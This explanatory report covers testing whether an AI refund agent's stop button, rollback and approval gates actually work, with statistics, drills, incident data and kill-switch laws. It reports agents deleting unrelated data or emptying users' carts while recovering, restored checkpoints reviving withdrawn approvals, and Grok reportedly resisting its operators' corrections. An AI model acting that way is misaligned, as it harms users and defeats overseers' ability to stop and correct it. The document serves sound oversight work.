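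The opposite mismatch arises when a rollback restores the records but the agent keeps its notes. After a complete rollback, a note such as "courier booked, customer informed" is wrong about the courier and misleading about the customer, who has since received a correction. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory that keeps lessons from an abandoned attempt but leaves out claims about the current state. Observations that depend on undone actions count as history, and the agent has to check them again before relying on them. If the refund agent keeps notes between attempts, the tester should leave them in place for step 6.

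Restoring a checkpoint can also bring back permissions that staff have withdrawn. Suppose staff approve a refund, the harness saves a checkpoint, and staff then withdraw the approval. If the approval is part of the checkpoint, a restore brings it back, and the agent can pay without asking anyone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calls this "authority resurrection", a term from the work on ACRFence, a system that guards against it by keeping a record of irreversible effects. To test for it, staff can withdraw an approval, restore the older checkpoint and have the script request the payment again, which the gate should refuse. Approvals, cancellations and stop commands should be kept in a store that rollbacks don't change.

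If a company has no rollback tool, it may leave the repair to the agent. Trofimov and Novikov measured how agents cope when their code fails halfway through a series of changes. In 30 of 143 confirmed cases with a clear outcome, the agent did further harm while recovering. After weighting the cases to represent all the recorded failures, they estimate the rate at about 25 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 16 to 34. In 20 of the 30 cases the agent repeated a change, in four it deleted data unrelated to the task, and in six it made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. In three of the deletions, the agent emptied a shopping cart that the user had filled before the run began.

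Nearly all the confirmed cases involved a simulated shopping app, and one small model, gpt-oss-20b, accounted for more than half of them. Some of the new mistakes may also have been ordinary planning errors unrelated to the failure. Still, in all 30 cases the damage remained at the end of the run. A monitor for repeated calls would have caught 75 per cent of the duplicates in the whole sample but only 41 per cent of all the harm, because it can't detect a deletion or a wrong order that happens for the first time.

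Trofimov and Novikov conclude that a harness should limit what an agent may change while it recovers. The list of changes completed before the failure shows what the agent did, but doesn't give it permission to delete those things. Under such a limit, the refund agent could propose a clean-up, which would then go through the same approval gate as the original refund.

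## How many trials, how often, and checked by whom

Suppose a tester presses Stop on the refund agent in 60 test runs, and no effect commits after the deadline in any of them. The stop could still be failing almost one time in 20. With a true failure rate of 5 per cent, each run has a 95 per cent chance of passing, and all 60 would pass about 4.6 per cent of the time (0.95^60). That result is unlikely at a 5 per cent failure rate but more likely at much lower rates, so the test can't rule those out.

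### What a clean record proves

Statisticians express this as an upper limit at 95 per cent confidence. It is the failure rate p at which a clean record of n independent runs would turn up only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

| Runs without a failure | The true failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer unless there are very few runs. The same calculation produced the limit of about 15 per cent for Claude's 19 turns in Khan's τ-bench test.

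Whether a 5 per cent failure rate is good enough depends on how often staff need the stop. If they press it ten times a year, it has about a 40 per cent chance of failing at least once that year. With a 1 per cent failure rate, the chance is about 10 per cent.

One failure in 60 runs raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 4.9 to 7.7 per cent. A tester who wants that limit below 1 per cent needs 473 runs with one failure, instead of 299 with none. After repairing the fault, the tester has to start the count again rather than repeat only the failed run, because the other 59 runs tested the old software. The tester should also set the number of runs in advance, because stopping when the record happens to look good tends to make the reported failure rate too low.

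Void trials don't count towards n. If the agent had nothing left to send in 15 of the 60 runs, only 45 remain, and the limit is 6.4 per cent. A script can shorten the testing by running dozens of trials at once in separate copies of the test system. One after another, 299 runs would take 25 days, because each includes a two-hour watch for late effects.

### Repeats of the same workflow

The formula assumes that runs are independent. Repeated runs of one workflow often aren't, because a stop usually fails for a reason that persists across runs. In Khan's random workflows, for example, an effect's position completely determined whether it escaped the pause, so running one of them another 20 times would have added almost no information.

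Survey statisticians correct for this with a number called the intra-cluster correlation, ρ. It is 0 if repeats of one workflow are no more alike than runs of different workflows, and 1 if all repeats of a workflow have the same result. With m runs of each workflow, the total is worth this many independent runs:

effective runs = total runs / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

For 12 workflows with 20 runs each and a correlation of 0.5, this gives 240 / 10.5, or about 23. The table shows how that number changes if a tester spreads the 240 runs differently.

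| Design | Effective runs at ρ = 0.5 | Upper limit if none fails |
|---|---|---|
| 12 workflows, 20 runs each | 23 | 12% |
| 24 workflows, 10 runs each | 44 | 7% |
| 60 workflows, 4 runs each | 96 | 3% |
| 240 workflows, 1 run each | 240 | 1.2% |

More repeats hardly help. With 1,000 runs of each of the 12 workflows, the tester would have 12,000 runs worth 24 independent ones.

The limits in the last column are rough, because the correction was designed for averages and works less well when nothing fails. The tester also can't estimate ρ from a record with no failures, so they have to assume a value or take one from a similar test in which some runs failed. Assuming a high value is safer, because repeats can agree completely, as they did on several UndoBench workflows.

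The shop can easily vary its tests. Five pending effects, four moments for pressing Stop and three levels of load make 60 different situations, and running each once is far more useful than pressing Stop 60 times during the same payment. But repeating tests doesn't cover a situation the tester left out. For example, Summer Yue could have repeated her trial on the toy inbox 299 times without triggering compaction.

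### How often to test again

A stop mechanism that passed every test in January may not work in June. Engineers who maintain emergency valves and similar equipment have the same problem, because a seized valve looks normal until somebody needs it. They test the equipment at fixed intervals, a practice called proof testing, and choose the interval with a simple formula.

Suppose hidden failures occur at a constant rate of λ per year, and a test every T years finds and repairs them. If λT is small, it is roughly the chance of a failure between two tests. A failure can come at any point in the interval, so on average the equipment then stays broken for half of it. Multiplying the two gives the average share of time for which the equipment is broken:

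average unavailability ≈ λT / 2

The exact version also allows for the fact that equipment which has already failed can't fail again before the next test:

average unavailability = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

At an invented rate of 0.2 hidden failures a year, or one every five years, the exact version gives these results:

| Interval between tests | Share of time the stop is broken |
|---|---|
| One year | 9.4% |
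| Three months | 2.5% |
| One month | 0.8% |
| One week | 0.2% |

All of this assumes the test finds every fault. Suppose the shop tests monthly, but a fifth of the possible faults affect only the courier's queue, which the test doesn't check. Those faults occur at a rate of 0.04 a year. Over five years, they alone would leave the stop broken about 9 per cent of the time on average, roughly as much as if the shop tested everything once a year. A quick monthly press of the button is therefore a poor substitute for a less frequent test of all five effects.

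No one appears to have published a rate of hidden failures for agents' stop mechanisms. An organisation can estimate its own rate from the faults its tests find, but this takes time. After one year without a fault, it can rule out only rates above three failures a year. At that rate, the stop mechanism would be broken 12 per cent of the time even with monthly tests.

The assumption of a constant failure rate also fits software poorly, because code rarely wears out. A stop mechanism is more likely to break when somebody changes the system around it. GitLab's backup job, for example, failed because of a mismatch between two versions of a database tool. It makes sense to retest after every relevant change, and also on a regular schedule to catch expired logins and unannounced changes.

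| Change | What it can break | Smallest useful retest |
|---|---|---|
| Model, or the service that supplies it | The agent may start requesting several changes in one turn, as Llama did when Khan switched providers | Reject a refund while the script requests all five changes together |
| Tools | An ordinary blocking function may replace one that cancellation could interrupt | Press Stop during a call to the new tool |
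| Permissions and credentials | A new permission may open a way around the gate, and a longer-lived token may outlast its revocation | Try the forbidden action, then reuse a copied token after the stop |
| Framework version | Pausing, resuming and cancelling may work differently | Repeat the small probes with logged effects |
| Prompt, memory or workload | The harness may drop an instruction or overlook a signal | Run the trigger tests with the longest realistic input |
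| Outside services | A payment provider may shorten its cancellation period | Order a rollback just before the period ends |

These retests take only a few runs each, so a team can do them before releasing a change and save the full set for scheduled testing. Suppliers sometimes update a model without changing its name. A small test every night would catch some of the resulting changes in behavior.

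### A live drill

Tests in an isolated copy leave out the real payment provider, the real logins and the person on call. A live drill includes them, using actions that do no harm if the stop fails. For the refund agent it could go like this:

1. The shop creates a customer account of its own, with its own bank card, mailbox and warehouse address. It warns the payment provider and the courier, and names one person who can call off the drill.
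2. A script submits four returns worth $1 each. One waits for approval, one has approval but no payment yet, one has a shipping job in the queue, and a child agent is working on the last.
3. An administrator withdraws the agent's permission to make payments. The approved refund should now fail. The tester confirms in the provider's log that it refused the request, then restores the permission. If the shop withdrew the permission and pressed Stop together, nobody could tell which of them had worked.
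4. The script requests a $1 refund for an order that nobody returned, which should alert the person on call. That person knows that drills take place but not when. They have to notice the alert, log in with their own account and press Stop.
5. For two hours the tester watches the provider's list, the queue, the courier's bookings, the mailbox and the child agent's log through separate logins. The tester also tries a copied access token every few seconds until the service refuses it.
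6. Staff order a rollback and restart the agent. The tester checks that real refunds held up by the drill go through exactly once.

The tester records when the alert appeared and when somebody pressed Stop, because that delay adds to the stop latency. If the stop fails, the shop loses a few dollars and perhaps a courier's trip. The shop also learns that its agent has been running without a working stop, and should keep the agent off until someone has repaired the stop.

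Sandbox tests cover human behavior worst. In *The Law of Stop*, law professor Perez (2026) recounts an accident at a Boston-area railway station in February 2026. A man fell on an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. For more than twenty minutes, riders walked past without pressing the marked stop button beside them, though pressing it required no permission or expertise. The man died ten days later. Perez also describes the opposite danger, that someone stops an escalator for no reason and injures the people on it.

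Drills can't replace the sandbox tests, mainly because there are too few of them to measure a failure rate well. Twelve monthly drills without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of 22 per cent, even if all 12 were independent. The four-way comparison with the stop on and off also has to stay in the isolated copy. Drills are useful for finding out what the sandbox left out.

Cost limits the number of drills. The Stop button for a single refund doesn't affect other refunds, so testing it need not delay any customer, but testing the emergency stop for the whole agent delays everyone. Suppose the shop expects one emergency a year, in which a broken stop would cost an extra $20,000. At the failure rate in the earlier table, going from yearly to monthly drills cuts the time the stop is broken by about 8.5 percentage points and saves about $1,700 a year on average. The 11 extra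 drills are worthwhile if each costs less than about $155 in staff time and delayed refunds. Going from monthly to weekly would save only about another $130 a year, or roughly $3 per extra drill.

These figures are invented and exclude harm that money can't repair. An agent that controls something more dangerous than refunds would justify more frequent drills, but stopping it abruptly might also do more damage, so the shop's testing plan would need changes.

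### Stops in 1,213 reported incidents

Perez also examined how often anything stops a harmful AI system in practice. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue run by a nonprofit, held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. Perez used 80 to develop a coding scheme and had two AI models from competing companies, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, code the other 1,400 independently. For each incident, the models recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what had stopped the system, and whether a stop had been feasible. If a stop was feasible but absent, they also recorded whether the missing element was technology or legal or institutional authority. Perez settled the disagreements under a written procedure and removed 187 incidents where AI was incidental, leaving 1,213.

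| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company or other private body stopped the system | 76 |
| A government agency or official ordered a stop | 58 |
| A court ordered a stop | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut the system off | 34 |
| A technical stop inside the system worked | 32 |
| No stop, though somebody could have used one | 340 |
| No stop, because the authority to require one was missing | 506 |
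| No stop, because the technology was missing | 126 |

Nothing stopped the system in 972 incidents, or 80 per cent. That figure isn't a failure rate for stop mechanisms, because the database collects things that went wrong, and a stop that prevents harm is less likely to get into it, as Perez acknowledges. Perez also didn't count withdrawing a system after the harm was complete as a stop. When a security robot ran into a small child at a shopping mall and resumed its patrol, Perez counted the incident as unstopped, although the mall docked its robots within days.

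Missing authority accounts for a large share of the cases partly because Perez classed deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as legal gaps. A reader who thinks the technology to screen such content is also missing would reclassify many of them. Either way, the pattern is different for autonomous systems. Among 35 incidents in which such a system had no stop but could have had one, the technology was missing in 30. That supports testing the technology first, but 15 of the 30 involved vehicles and eight involved robots. Only six involved software agents, so the study provides little evidence about systems like the refund agent.

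Perez's data also can't show how often a stop fails after someone has activated it. The feasibility scale runs from "available and used" to "not feasible even in principle", but has no value for "used, but it didn't work". In 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers and, by Perez's description, resisted its operators' first attempts to correct it. The data list that incident as unstopped for lack of legal authority. The 340 incidents in which nobody used an available stop are more useful here, because they are a reason to include the person on call in a drill. That number is also uncertain, since the two models agreed on feasibility in only about 60 per cent of incidents.

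### What governments ask for

Perez surveyed forty AI laws, standards and company policies and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. Three of those, in the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to an AI system while it is running. The others cover matters such as suspending a service or withdrawing a licence.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that a person can interrupt a high-risk system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and that the system halts in a safe state. Perez criticises such requirements for not specifying who may stop the system, when, and what counts as safe. For the refund agent, a safe state would have to include balanced accounts. The agent would probably fall outside this duty, though, because the Act reserves the high-risk label for uses such as hiring and critical infrastructure. According to The National Law Review's *EU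 Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment moved the start of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

California has come closest to asking for evidence that a stop works. On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26*, which directs a state agency to recommend whether the law should require a "kill switch" for frontier models, the most capable AI models, and ongoing verification by an independent organisation that the switch works. The order itself does not require any company to have a kill switch.

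Under the agency's November recommendations, developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. By the formula for clean records, one successful demonstration rules out only failure rates above 95 per cent, and it doesn't show whether the shutdown will work the following year. Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes the proposal as "verified risk-containment protocols", which could mean either a single demonstration or ongoing verification.

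The state could also order an immediate shutdown if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the order would take effect at once while a court reviewed it, and that officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the danger. None of this is law, but Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reported on 26 November that Newsom's administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed before he left office. Legislators were due back on 7 December.

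Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. According to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it. The bill would generally cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop and earn at least $500 million a year, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). After an order, the developer would have to preserve its records and confirm that it had carried out the measures, which officials could check through audits, operational data and inspections. Because these checks would follow the order, they would find a faulty shutdown only after it had failed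 in an emergency. According to Perez, Congress had not enacted any such regime by early October.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, objects in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that companies would do only the legal minimum, creating "a sort of false baseline of safety". That is a serious risk if a company can comply by only describing a switch, but the objection is weaker when the rule requires test results, because a low measured failure rate is useful even if the company only wanted to satisfy the regulator.

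The American proposals concern model developers, and a shop couldn't rely on those developers' tests. If a developer shut down the model behind the refund agent, the agent would stop requesting refunds, but the courier would still collect the lamp if that job was already queued.

In its interim advice of 20 August 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) tells organisations that run agents to make sure they can halt autonomous activity immediately. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, this includes cutting the agent's network access and its connection to the model when necessary. The NCSC also warns against relying only on safeguards built into a model or an agent framework, which fits Khan's results. Testing whether a halt is immediate requires a specific time limit, such as the shop's five seconds. Earlier NCSC guidance,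 described in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, asks teams to decide before deployment who can stop the agent, and a drill will show whether that person is able to do it.

### Who checks the test

The people who built a stop mechanism know best where it might fail, but they tend to test the cases they had in mind when they built it. An outsider can do a lot to correct for this without running all 299 trials, by choosing the situations and the moments for pressing Stop, reading the payment provider's list through a separate login, and repeating a sample of the runs. In a small shop, the outsider could be a colleague from accounts.

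A check by a paid outside company isn't necessarily independent. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. CalMatters reports that the state's advisers suggest licensing auditors and considering whether officials should assign them to companies. Auditors also need to be competent. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports that CREST, a nonprofit body for the security industry, has launched a standard and an accreditation for firms that test AI systems. Accreditation can show that a firm is qualified, but the buyer still has to ask whether the firm tested the stop mechanism.

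Two checkers can also make the same mistake. Perez re-examined 24 incidents on which Claude and Codex had agreed, and changed the coding in five. These incidents were chosen because they were difficult, so the error rate across the whole study is probably lower. A company that has one AI model test its stop mechanism and another review the results should still have a person compare some of the runs with the payment provider's records.

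### What a credible test report contains

A credible report gives a sceptical reader enough detail to repeat the test. For the refund agent it would fit on a page, with the raw logs attached:

1. The date, and the exact versions of the model, framework, tools, prompt and permissions.
2. The requirements, including what counts as a failure, with proof that the team wrote them before the first run.
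3. The independent records that the tester read for each effect, and the planted errors that the oracles caught and missed.
4. The number of different situations, the number of runs of each, and the number of void runs with the reasons.
5. Missed stops and false stops as counts, such as "4 of 50", with upper limits that allow for repeated workflows.
6. The rate of harmful effects with the stop on and with it off, and how the tester switched it off.
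7. The average and longest time to the last effect after a stop, and the number of effects that got through.
8. The failures that the tester injected, including those in the path of the stop command, and the moment of each.
9. For every effect, whether the rollback undid it, offset it or left it standing, along with any new damage and lost work.
10. The results of the latest live drill, including how long the person on call took to press Stop and how many customers had to wait.
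11. Every failure found, what the team changed afterwards, and which tests it repeated.
12. What nobody tested, such as a real provider's weekend delays.
13. Who built the mechanism, who tested it, who paid for the test, and who chose the cases.
14. The date of the next full test, the changes that would require an earlier one, and the person who decides whether the agent may run again after a failure.
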